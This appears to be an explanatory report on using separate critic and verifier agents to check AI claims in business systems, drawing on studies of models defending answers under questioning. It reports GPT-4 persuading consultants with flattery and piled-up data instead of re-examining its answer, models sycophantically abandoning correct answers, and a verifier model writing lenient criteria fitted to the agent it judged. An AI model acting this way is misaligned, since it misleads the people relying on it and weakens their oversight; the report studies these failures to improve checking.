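# Separate critic and verifier agents for checking AI claims in enterprise systems

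## What a separate checking agent is

A separate checking agent is an AI system that tests the claims of another AI system and takes no part in the conversation that produced them. Software developers already run such agents on program code. Some management writers now recommend them for reports, forecasts and other business work, because a language model may defend its answer when a user questions it instead of re-examining it. Most of the measurements come from code, where running the program often shows whether it is correct, while a sales forecast can't be tested that way before someone has to act on it.

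### Models, agents and context

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens before it, then selects one, appends it and repeats. Developers first fit the model to a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This later training rewards right answers, but nothing in the process of choosing the next token checks whether the sentence is true. A researcher in London Business School's *5 things to know about AI* calls such models "generating machines" with "no engine for accuracy in them", which understates the effect of the later training.

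The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. The context is the text in that window at a given moment: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, documents, and the model's own earlier replies. A session is one continuous exchange with one growing context. A new session starts with none of the old exchange unless the surrounding software copies some of it in.

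Everything in the context affects the next output because all of it enters the formula above. Suppose a model forecasts rising sales, gives three paragraphs of reasons, and is then asked by the user whether it is sure. It computes its reply from a text that already contains the forecast and the reasons. One likely reply is further support for the forecast. Another is giving way to the user, since training can also push a model towards agreement. A fresh session given only the sales data would compute its answer without the earlier forecast or the reasons for it.

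Checking agents are open to the same influence. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a model had to write the criteria for scoring the work of an AI agent that operates a computer through its screen. The model wrote lenient criteria that it "knew the agent could satisfy", or criteria that matched what the agent had done rather than what the task required. It could write the second kind only if its context included information about the agent's behaviour.

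An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* gives database look-ups, emails and financial transactions as examples of tool use. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, passes the model's requests to the tools, adds the results to the model's context and calls the model again until the work is finished.

### From request to decision

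Take a company that sells software by subscription. A manager asks for a one-page report on churn, the share of customers who cancel in a given period. With a checking agent in place, the work moves through these steps:

1. The manager sends the request to the author agent, the agent that does the primary work and talks with the user. What passes along this link is the task in words, plus any files and limits.
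2. The author agent queries the customer database, reads some marketing notes and writes the report. The report is the artifact, the finished output under review. The record of queries, tool results and reasoning behind it is the trajectory.
3. The harness hands the checking agent the manager's original request and the artifact, and usually gives it access to the same data. It may hand over the trajectory as well. Keeping the author agent's conversation and reasoning out of what the checking agent reads is context isolation.
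4. The checking agent runs its own queries and returns findings: objections or verdicts, ideally with the evidence attached.
5. The findings go back to the author agent, which revises the report, or they go to a person or a rule that accepts or rejects it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, built this pipeline for programming tasks. Their critic started in a fresh context with the task specification and access to the live sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which the author agent had worked. It could run checks there but was not allowed to change the work. That restriction seems wise for a business system too, because if the checker repairs a report, someone else has to check the repair. The critic sent its findings back to the author agent for revision. Averaged over seven coding models, the critic raised the share of tasks solved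 by 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks and the review setup.

The same researchers also tried having the author agent do the checking, prompted by instructions at the start, reminders during the work, or a gate at the end that reopened the work for another look. Agents seem to need this prompting, since after a turn in which they edited files, the author agents ran a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run in only 6.2 to 13.6% of cases. None of these designs counts as a separate checking agent, because the author agent still has its own trajectory in the context when it checks.

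### Critics, verifiers and their neighbours

Suppose the churn report says, "Churn fell from 5% to 4% last quarter because of our new welcome emails." This sentence makes one claim about a number and another about a cause, and the result of checking them depends on who or what checks them.

A critic is an agent told to look for reasons the author agent's work may be wrong. On this sentence, it might object that a price cut began in the same month as the emails, or that the company stopped counting paused accounts as cancellations in July. It might also object that the emails reached only new customers, who are too few to change the total much. Some of these objections may be mistaken, because the instruction pushes the critic to find problems. An objection to a correct claim is a false alarm.

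A verifier is an agent told to decide, against evidence, whether a stated claim or requirement holds. Suppose the claim is that the cancellation rate fell from 5% to 4% between two quarters because of emails sent to customers. The verifier would count the cancellations in the database. If 100 of 2,000 customers cancelled in the earlier quarter and 80 of 2,000 in the later one, that part of the claim is correct. To check whether the emails caused the drop, it would look for a comparison between customers who received them and similar customers who did not. If it finds none, it should return "not established" rather than "false". Critics and verifiers can both let a wrong claim through, which is called a miss, or flag a correct one.

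*Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a verifier for each task. The verifier has to decide whether a candidate answer completed the task, without a reference answer. The instructions forbid the model from solving the task itself or writing a verifier that passes or fails everything, since the verifier has to separate correct candidates from wrong ones. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which reports tests on a simulated personal assistant with requests such as "audit my subscriptions", allows one look-up to serve several criteria but requires a separate verdict and "receipt" for each. In the churn report, a single reading of the cancellation table could be used to check both the number and the cause, but a pass on the number would not count as a pass on the cause.

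A scoring judge is a model that grades an output or ranks several. It might give the churn paragraph 7 out of 10 for clarity and plausibility, or rank it above another draft. That helps a company choose between drafts, but the manager can't learn from a bare score whether the emails had any effect. A judge that scores against a detailed list of criteria is closer to a verifier.

A debater has a side before it looks at the evidence. One agent argues that the emails cut churn, another argues that they did not, and a third party decides between them. Unlike a debater, a critic can report that it found no problems.

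A fixed software test is a script that someone wrote in advance. It might recompute churn from the database and fail any report whose figure is off by more than 0.1 percentage points. It takes almost no computing power and gives the same result every time on the same data, however the report is worded. But it will miss the price cut unless the person who wrote it included a check for price cuts.

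In this report, "checking agent" means either a critic or a verifier, where the difference does not matter. Researchers use these terms loosely. The critic that Zhang and colleagues built runs its own tests, so it does part of a verifier's job. *Veritas* produces a verifier as a file that other software can load and call, so it closely resembles a software test that a model has written for a particular task. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* counts scoring judges among the existing verifiers. The instruction that a vendor's "critic" or "verifier" runs under and the form of its findings are better guides to what it does than its label.

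### Where the enterprise proposal comes from

Ferrazzi and Smith state the business version of the idea clearly in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, an article for chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run a company's information technology. They criticize the "human in the loop", the policy of having a person review a model's output before the company relies on it. They start from a study in which consultants challenged GPT-4's answers and the exchange drifted, in MIT Sloan's summary, towards "something closer to a sales pitch". In their view, a person who reviews an answer by arguing with the model that wrote it is too exposed to the model's influence to count as an independent check.

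They propose separating generation from validation. Their central claim is that "structured disagreement is one of the few reliable ways to weaken persuasive lock-in," but they don't define "structured disagreement" or "persuasive lock-in." Persuasive lock-in is best understood as a state in which a person or agent keeps accepting a claim because of how it is defended, regardless of the evidence. Structured disagreement is a procedure that assigns some agents to object and sets rules for hearing and settling their objections.

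They recommend three steps for CIOs. The first is to validate consequential work outside the original session, using a second model, a structured set of tests or a designated verifier. The second is to watch for signs of persuasion, such as confidence that rises after a challenge, answers that grow longer under scrutiny, and reassurance just when the user objects. The third is to decide who may challenge a model, with what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

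The article is commentary. The World Economic Forum describes Ferrazzi as a bestselling author, investor and coach to executive teams. The article cites no study or figure to support the word "reliable" in its central sentence. It refers to interviews with people who build and run enterprise systems, but gives no numbers. Its one worked example is Scout, a platform with competing agents, voting records and a dedicated critic role, and the only person who speaks for Scout is its own chief innovation officer. As Ferrazzi and Smith describe it, the consultant study documents the problem and suggests parallel agents as a remedy, but does not test them. The article states the idea well but gives a company little reason to expect that it works.

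### The two-person approval rule

Companies have long handled a similar problem among people. In banking, one employee creates a payment and another approves it. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, calls them the "maker" and the "checker" and says the checker can catch scams, stolen passwords, typing errors in an account number or amount, and fraud by the maker. Kayhan manages fraud risk at Citi and is describing a feature of the bank's own platforms, and gives no figures for how much a checker stops.

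Auditors call the wider principle segregation of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes it as ensuring that no one individual controls all critical stages of a process. The core principles for bank supervision on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website list it under the "four-eyes principle", along with cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. They also say that when a bank uses a mathematical model to value its positions, a function independent of the risk-taking units must validate the model regularly. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives programmers a similar rule, that "the maker should not be the approver", and puts the two roles in different agents, sessions or models.

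The payment scam is the part of the analogy that fits best. A fraudster who has won over one employee with a string of emails has usually not written to the checker, who sees only a request to pay an unfamiliar account. Context isolation is meant to have the same effect.

Other parts of the comparison fit badly. A payment checker can often compare the account number with an invoice, but there is no such document for checking a claim like "because of our new welcome emails". The Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* requires the second person to be "independent and competent". Under the BIS principles, independence for people means in practice that the business lines under review should not set the pay of the staff who control them. Pay is irrelevant to two sessions of the same model, but they share all their training, so they may well share blind spots. When two models make errors on the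 same items more often than chance would predict, those errors are called correlated errors. The more of them there are, the less a second check is worth.

### The choices a builder has to make

The checking agent can read only the artifact and the data, or it can read the trajectory as well. The trajectory may hold useful evidence, but it also contains reasoning that could persuade the checker. The checker can use the author agent's own model in a new session, a stronger model, or a model from another developer, whose errors may overlap less with the author's. Someone also has to turn claims into tests. For the churn sentence, that means deciding what the database would look like if the emails had had no effect.

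A company also has to choose how agents raise and answer objections. A single critic may report once, or several agents may object over several rounds, with or without a reply from the author agent. The company must decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss, and how much computing and staff time to use. Kayhan's banking customers choose which types and values of transaction need a second approval, and a company could limit the use of checking agents in the same way. It also needs a way to settle disputes, such as when the critic points to the price cut and the author agent stands by the emails. The manager who asked for the report could decide, the author agent could decide, or a rule could hold the report back until someone has answered the objection.

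## How models defend their answers when questioned

Most of the business case for a separate checking agent comes from one study. In the working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Katherine Kellogg and three colleagues report that when staff of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned answers from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the model kept its conclusion and tried harder to persuade them. They call this "persuasion bombing". Models can also do the opposite and agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Either failure makes questioning a poor way to find out whether an answer is right, but the case for a second agent needs further argument.

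### The consultant study

Each consultant used invented interview notes and business data to write a memo advising the chief executive of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, reports that each memo received one score for whether it picked the right brand and another for how persuasive it was. The consultants could use a chat platform built on GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked, and the platform recorded every exchange. The researchers deliberately made the case hard for GPT-4. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a wiki summary of the larger experiment behind the study, a correct answer required combining the spreadsheet with the interviews.

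Two accounts of the study give different figures for its size, but they seem to count different groups. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, which is all the junior associates and consultants who had GPT-4 for this case. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) gives 72, which is the number who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The 72 are probably a subset of the 244.

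It is less clear how many prompts the 72 consultants sent. Walsh gives 4,339 alongside the 72, which would be about 60 prompts each. But Fortune (2026) reports nearly 5,000 interactions for all 244 people. If both figures count the same thing, the other 172 people averaged fewer than four prompts each, which seems too low given that 60% of the whole group worked with GPT-4 through every stage of the task. So the 4,339 prompts probably come from more than the 72 consultants.

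Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, reports 132 validation attempts by 72 people, or fewer than two each on average. Unless one attempt could span several prompts, the finding about rising pressure may depend on a small number of long exchanges. The company claims that the pattern held "without exception". Walsh's weaker claim, that it happened often, is easier to believe.

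The researchers classified both sides of the logged exchanges. State of AI, a consultant's research site, lists three ways the consultants tried to validate an answer: checking a fact, exposing an inconsistency, and pushing back with an alternative. The researchers distinguished 14 tactics in the model's replies and sorted them under Aristotle's three headings for rhetoric: ethos (credibility), logos (logic) and pathos (emotion). Some of these classifications take judgement. For example, when a GPT-4 reply contains an admission of error but the same recommendation, the admission may be a rhetorical move, or the error may really have been too small to change the recommendation. Neither Walsh nor State of AI reports how often two coders agreed on a classification.

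### Three kinds of appeal

GPT-4 appealed to credibility by apologizing for errors but calling them minor, showing its calculations, or shifting the blame. Walsh quotes one reply that began with an apology and continued, "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

The appeals to logic consisted of comparisons, precise-looking figures and new framings that led back to the same recommendation. Consultants had not asked for much of this material, such as the dashboards, macroeconomic indicators and supply-chain analyses that State of AI mentions. *Validating LLM Output?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the researchers' own article, warns that the volume of material could overwhelm users and convince them to override their expert judgement.

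GPT-4 appealed to emotion by echoing the consultant's wording and using "we", as if the two were partners. It wrote "You are correct in your assessment" to one consultant and praised another's "sharp eye for detail".

Walsh describes an escalation in three stages. When first challenged, GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered the consultant, and gave assurances of its effort and transparency. Under continued questioning, it used a wider mix of all three appeals. State of AI puts more weight on credibility, and describes a typical reply in which the model apologizes, seems to concede, and then restates the recommendation with new data.

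In the churn report, this pattern might start when a manager doubts that the welcome emails cut cancellations. The model produces a table of how many customers opened the emails. When the manager asks again, the reply contains thanks for the careful reading and an apology for unclear wording. The reply to a third question is a longer argument that combines all of this. None of the replies includes the comparison with similar customers who received no emails.

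### How far the finding reaches

The logs are good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote but weaker evidence of persuasive lock-in, which depends on what the consultants went on to believe. Randazzo told MIT Sloan that the human "is persuaded — or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but Walsh doesn't say how many consultants this happened to. State of AI goes further and claims that the reviewer who pushes hardest is most likely to end up accepting the original answer, but it gives no figure either.

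The larger experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), did measure outcomes, comparing consultants who had GPT-4 with others who worked without AI. According to Business Data Solutions, 84.5% of the consultants without AI answered the brand case correctly, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. This average drop of about 19 percentage points is the best evidence that relying on the model did harm on this task.

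Persuasion is one possible cause of the drop, and copying is another. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes 27% of the consultants as "self-automators", who handed over nearly the whole task in one or two prompts. Of these, 44% accepted GPT-4's output unchanged and hardly challenged it. They were about 12% of everyone with GPT-4. If all of them were wrong, and would have matched the group without AI had they not used it, they alone would account for about ten of the 19 points.

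Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand, which also casts some doubt on the word "persuasion". If GPT-4 often recommended that brand, some of what the researchers coded as persuasion was a defence of a correct answer. If it usually recommended the wrong one, it often failed to persuade the consultants. Both may have happened to some extent, and the 72 consultants who tried to validate its answers may have done better or worse than the rest.

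Downes (2026), who comments on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 is an old model and doubts that the case has a correct answer. He points out that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's judgement. His doubt about the answer seems too strong, since more than four in five consultants without AI arrived at it independently. They could all have made the same mistake, but the answer is not just one professor's opinion. The model's age is a bigger problem, because companies now use models trained years later, which may defend their answers either more or less than GPT-4 did.

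The study also lacked a comparison group for the challenges. To show that pushback causes persuasion, researchers would have to follow the same answers with a hostile challenge in some cases, a neutral request to recalculate in others, and an unrelated question in the rest. Without that comparison, the consultants who pushed hardest may simply have had the longest conversations or the worst answers. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, explains the behaviour by saying that systems like GPT-4 are "designed for adoption and stickiness", but chat logs aren't enough to confirm or rule out a claim about the developer's aims.

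The researchers recommend training staff to recognize the tactics, checking facts outside the chat, prompting for neutral, academic answers, and using separate checking agents, which they call "judge agents". They did not test any of these remedies on the consultants. The closest evidence in their data comes from a group they call "centaurs", about 34 of the 244 consultants (14%), who kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for narrow questions. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations of any group, but nobody assigned them to work that way, and they may have been better analysts to begin with.

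### When the model gives way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by Anthropic which found that leading AI assistants can systematically favour answers that match a user's views over truthful ones. The people whose preferences guide training sometimes prefer the agreeable answer, so training can strengthen this tendency. If a manager complains that a correct churn rate of 4% looks too low, the model may change it.

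Ferrazzi and Smith also cite a Stanford study of 11 models, published in *Science*. The models affirmed users' actions substantially more often than humans did, and users often preferred the more agreeable models. The study is good evidence that models tend to agree with users, but its scenarios concerned advice about dealings with other people, so it didn't measure how often a model abandons a correct factual answer when questioned.

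*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to that question. It introduces a test that puts a model under pressure for several turns and records whether its position changes. Corrective pressure pushes the model away from a wrong answer, and misleading pressure pushes it away from a right one. A fair test needs both, because a model that never changed its answer would look perfect under misleading pressure alone, and one that always changed it when pressed would look perfect under corrective pressure alone.

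A user can easily mistake a model's stubbornness for sycophancy. GPT-4's replies to the consultants were full of agreement and apology, but its recommendation didn't change. So a user who gets an apology has to check whether the conclusion changed. If it did, the user still doesn't know whether the objection contained a good reason or whether the model would have changed its answer after any objection.

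### Why a challenge is a weak test

A challenge is useful as a test only if the model reacts differently when it is right and when it is wrong. Let *r* be the probability that it stands by a correct answer, and *w* the probability that it stands by a wrong one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

odds that the answer is correct, once the model has stood by it = odds before the challenge × (*r* / *w*)

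If *r* and *w* are equal, the challenge has no value, however long and thoughtful the reply. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to some kind of question are correct, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The table shows three hypothetical models.

| Model | Stands by correct answers (*r*) | Stands by wrong answers (*w*) | Chance the answer is correct if the model stands by it | Chance the original answer was correct if the model gives way |
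|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 95% | 90% | 61% | 43% |
| Pliable | 30% | 25% | 64% | 58% |
| Responsive to truth | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |

When the stubborn model replies "yes, I'm sure", the user's confidence in its answer should rise only from 60% to 61%. It would be more informative if the model backed down, but it does so in only 7% of challenges. The pliable model backs down most of the time, and this gives the user almost no information about whether its answer was correct. Questioning is worth the effort only with the model in the last row, and a user who sees a single reply can't tell which model gave it.

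Walsh does not report the actual values of *r* and *w* for GPT-4 on the brand case, which would settle much of the argument about the consultant study. To get them, the researchers would have to sort the challenged answers into right and wrong ones and count how often GPT-4 kept each kind.

The two rates probably also change with the way the user asks. A manager who hoped for falling churn will question bad news harder than good news. If the model changes its answers easily under questioning, it will revise the bad news and keep the good news, which the manager hardly challenged. The final report then reflects what the manager wanted to hear, though he may sincerely believe that he checked the model's work.

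### How persuasive models are

A weak test can mislead users, because measurements of AI persuasion suggest that many will give the model's reply more weight than it deserves. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports a pre-registered experiment, meaning that the researchers fixed its plan in advance. GPT-4's messages on divisive US political issues were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

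*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that newer systems beat champion debaters at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Moody, in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, notes that the studies asked participants for 14 minutes of conversation on average, which may be more attention than most people give to an opposing view in daily life. That limit matters less in an office, where someone may well work on one report with a model for an hour. The subject matter differs more from office work, because political opinions and charitable giving mostly can't be checked against a correct answer. The experiments therefore show that models can change people's minds, but not how often they change them from a right answer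 to a wrong one.

There is some evidence that business work can be persuasive without being accurate. According to Business Data Solutions, graders in the BCG experiment rated consultants' work as more coherent when the consultants had used AI, even if the answer was wrong. In the memos from the 244 consultants, centaurs were more accurate than "cyborgs", the 60% who worked with GPT-4 throughout, but Walsh reports that the two groups' memos were about equally persuasive.

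Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that models' persuasive power is limited because it depends on users' trust, which a model would lose if it kept giving out falsehoods. This is plausible where users find out about the errors. But a company may not learn for months, if ever, that a sales forecast or a claim about what caused a drop in churn was wrong, so it could keep trusting an inaccurate model for a long time.

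### From the findings to a separate checker

Ferrazzi and Smith use the consultant study to argue for separate checking in a few sentences. The full argument needs six premises, and some have better evidence than others.

1. A model's reply to a challenge depends on the pressure as well as on the truth. This is partly measured. The consultant logs document defence by one old model on one task, and the sycophancy research documents a pull towards agreement.
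2. The user therefore learns little from the reply. This follows only if the model stands by right and wrong answers at similar rates. The test in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* can measure that on questions of knowledge and safety, but the accounts of the consultant study give no such rates for a business case.
3. Users believe the reply anyway. Researchers have measured this for politics and donations. For business work, the coherence ratings make it likely, but they don't count anyone who changed their mind.
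4. An agent outside the conversation is free of that pressure. As far as the conversation goes, this needs no experiment, because the agent has none of it in its context. The artifact may still contain persuasive reasoning of its own.
5. The outside agent judges the claim more accurately than the author agent does under questioning. The critic that Zhang and colleagues built is encouraging evidence for code. The BCG researchers didn't test this for business judgement.
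6. The person in charge acts on the outside agent's finding, even when the author agent has a smoother story. The BCG researchers didn't test this either.

Even if the first three premises hold, they only support checking the model's answer outside the chat. A colleague with the data can do that, or an analyst with a spreadsheet, as the centaurs showed. The argument for using an AI agent is mostly about scale, since people can't recheck everything that models produce. Premise 5 therefore matters most to a company that wants to buy such a system, but the consultant study contains no business evidence for it.

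An experiment could test whether a separate checking agent helps. Researchers would give consultants a model's recommendation, right for some and wrong for others, and let them challenge it until the model had defended it at least once. They would then randomly assign the consultants to three groups. One would keep questioning the model, another would read the findings of a checking agent that had seen only the case files and the recommendation, and the third would spend the same time alone with the data. The researchers would count how many people moved from a wrong answer to a right one and how many moved from right to wrong, because a checking agent that led people to abandon right answers would be no improvement. If the group with the checking agent did no better than the group alone with the data, any benefit over further questioning would come from leaving the conversation, and the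 company could save the cost of the agent.

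## What the checking agent should see

A checking agent outside the conversation still needs material to read before it can object to a claim. The builder chooses that material, so context isolation is a matter of degree.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, writes the choice in probability notation. A checker that reads only the artifact draws its findings from P(findings | artifact), where the bar means "given". If it also reads G, the transcript of the conversation that produced the artifact, it draws them from P(findings | artifact, G). Suppose a model that reads only the churn report objects to the words "because of our new welcome emails" in six sessions out of ten. If the same model also reads a transcript in which the author agent has twice explained why only the emails could have cut churn, it may object in only three.

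A perfectly rational checker would lose nothing by reading the transcript, since it could give each statement the weight it deserves. The case for isolation therefore depends on models giving the transcript too much weight. Experiments on whether they do have had mixed results so far.

### Four sets of inputs

The first row of the table describes the most isolated checker. Each later row adds one input.

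| The checker reads | What the added input is good for | What it can bring with it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact only | Judging the text and figures as a stranger would | Objections to choices the user asked for |
| Artifact and original request | Spotting what the user wanted and didn't get | The user's hopes ("show how well the emails worked") |
| These plus the author agent's claims | A list of things to test, such as "I left out paused accounts" | Attention to what the author agent mentioned, at the expense of what it left out |
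| These plus the trajectory | Queries, tool results, failed attempts and skipped checks | The author agent's reasoning, and its reading of every ambiguous point |

The trajectory is the hardest of these to decide about. Suppose the author agent queried the cancellations for three date ranges and reported the only one in which churn fell. A checker that repeats the query with the stated dates will confirm the figure. Only the trajectory shows the two discarded ranges, but it also contains the author agent's reasons for discarding them, which may persuade the checker even if they are wrong. This concern has some basis, since *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that a model fitted its scoring criteria to an agent's behaviour once it had information about that behaviour.

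A checking agent that hasn't seen the conversation should usually still have full access to the customer database, because a report rarely contains the figures that would refute it.

### Models reviewing their own answers

The least isolated checker is the author agent itself, and researchers studied that case first. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer without outside feedback, and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

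Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains reported in earlier self-correction studies came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The experimenters ended the loop as soon as the model was right, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its maths answers, and the changes it did make turned right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones.

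Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables a model to correct itself on general tasks. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or when developers had trained it to self-correct on a large scale.

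These results show that self-review often failed, but they don't show that the conversation was the cause. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, came closer to that. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output, kept everything else identical, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the share of this ability that disappears when the error stands in the model's own output:

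blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own output / accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models not trained for long reasoning was 64.5%.

This explains how isolation can help, since a separate checker reads the author agent's work as someone else's text. But newer reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. The 64.5% figure also comes from planted errors. When Tsui presented models' real errors as coming from outside, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, no matter whose they appeared to be.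 A company that checks a reasoning model's work shouldn't expect much from merely presenting that work as someone else's.

### The same model in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested isolation directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them either in the session that had produced them or in a new one. Each kind of review ran three times on every artifact.

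Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer that reports four problems in an artifact, two of which match planted errors, has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% (two out of five) and an F1 of 44%. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two rates, so a reviewer can't do well by flagging every line, or by reporting one safe finding and stopping. Song computed all three figures for each review and then averaged them:

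| Where the review took place | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, single review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review after a first | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song first published different results in March 2026, reporting that the isolated review clearly beat a single review in the original session. That claim came from the first of the three runs, where the isolated review scored 37.2% and the single review scored 25.7%. In the second run, the isolated review scored lower, with 25.0% against 28.6%.

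Song later found a worse problem in the records of the third run of the same-session review. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings also appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file. Song could not confirm that they were unedited output from the model, so he excluded the run. That left 28.6% against 27.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). If the two kinds of review were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. With the third run included, the gap would have been statistically significant (p = 0.043).

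The isolated review still beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). If a company wants the same model to review something again, a new session seems better. Even this comparison has a flaw, because the isolated reviews were mostly in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. The scoring program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. It also treated a real, unplanted defect as a false alarm.

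In the later paper, Song also compared which planted errors the reviews found. Two isolated reviews of the same artifact had 52.2% of their matched errors in common, on average. An isolated review and a same-session review had 59.9% in common. If the conversation had made the reviewer miss particular errors, the overlap with the same-session review should have been lower than the overlap between isolated reviews.

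The experiment gives little evidence that isolation alone makes a model a better reviewer of its own work. But the isolated review's score ranged from 23.7% to 37.2% across runs, so the results are too noisy to rule out a gain of a few points.

### A critic in a fresh context

Zhang and colleagues measured a much larger benefit, in an experiment that changed several things at once. In 13 of their 17 designs, the author agent does the checking. In the other four, the separate critic does it in a fresh context. The seven coding models worked under each design on two sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench contains jobs in a command-line environment, such as configuring a web server. SWE-bench Verified contains reported faults in real open-source software for the agent to repair. Each model attempted each task three times.

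The table gives the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points averaged over the seven models, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without added checking.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
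| Gate at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76× | up to 1.56× |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

Self-checking looks less hopeless than it did in 2023. These author agents could run their code, so they had the kind of outside feedback that Kamoi and colleagues found necessary. A gate that only prompted them to re-read their changes raised their scores by less than a point on either set.

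In the most successful gate, the harness told the author agent that an automated check had found the task incomplete whenever the agent tried to finish or had used 80% of its time. No check had been run, and the message named no fault. The agents still gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, where the best critic gained 6.6. Much of a critic's gain on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come from making the author agent keep working. The critic clearly costs less to run, though, because it sends work back only when it has an objection.

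A critic can also catch an error that the author agent's own tests missed. In one task, the author agent, MiniMax-M2.5, had to write a search pattern that finds the date in any log line that also contains an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network. It tested the pattern, got the results it expected and declared the task finished. The critic had the task and the changes but no record of those tests. It tried a line with the date before the address, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern found nothing. The author agent then rewrote the pattern and passed the official grader. In a run without a critic, the same model passed 39 of its own tests but failed the grader.

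### Changes or trajectory, task or claims

The four critic designs differed in their inputs and instructions. Two critics read the task and a list of the lines the author agent had changed, and the other two also read the trajectory. A "task-first" critic built its checklist from the task alone, while a "claim-guided" critic also turned each of the author agent's claims into an item to refute.

| What the critic read | Checklist | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
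|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task and changes | Task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task, changes and trajectory | Claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Task, changes and trajectory | Task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Showing the critic the trajectory added about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench with either checklist. On SWE-bench Verified, it added a point for the claim-guided critic but lowered the task-first critic's score by 2.7 points.

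Zhang and colleagues also had people compare games, 3D scenes and other visual artifacts with versions made without added checking, without telling them which was which. Raters preferred the checked versions by a net 21.2 points when the critic read only the changes, and by 13.2 when it had the trajectory. Qwen3.8-Max accounts for much of both figures, but the other six models show the same order, with simple averages of about 11 and 4 points. Reading the trajectory also raised the critic's cost by 29 to 43% on the coding tasks. The researchers recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default, which seems right on cost alone.

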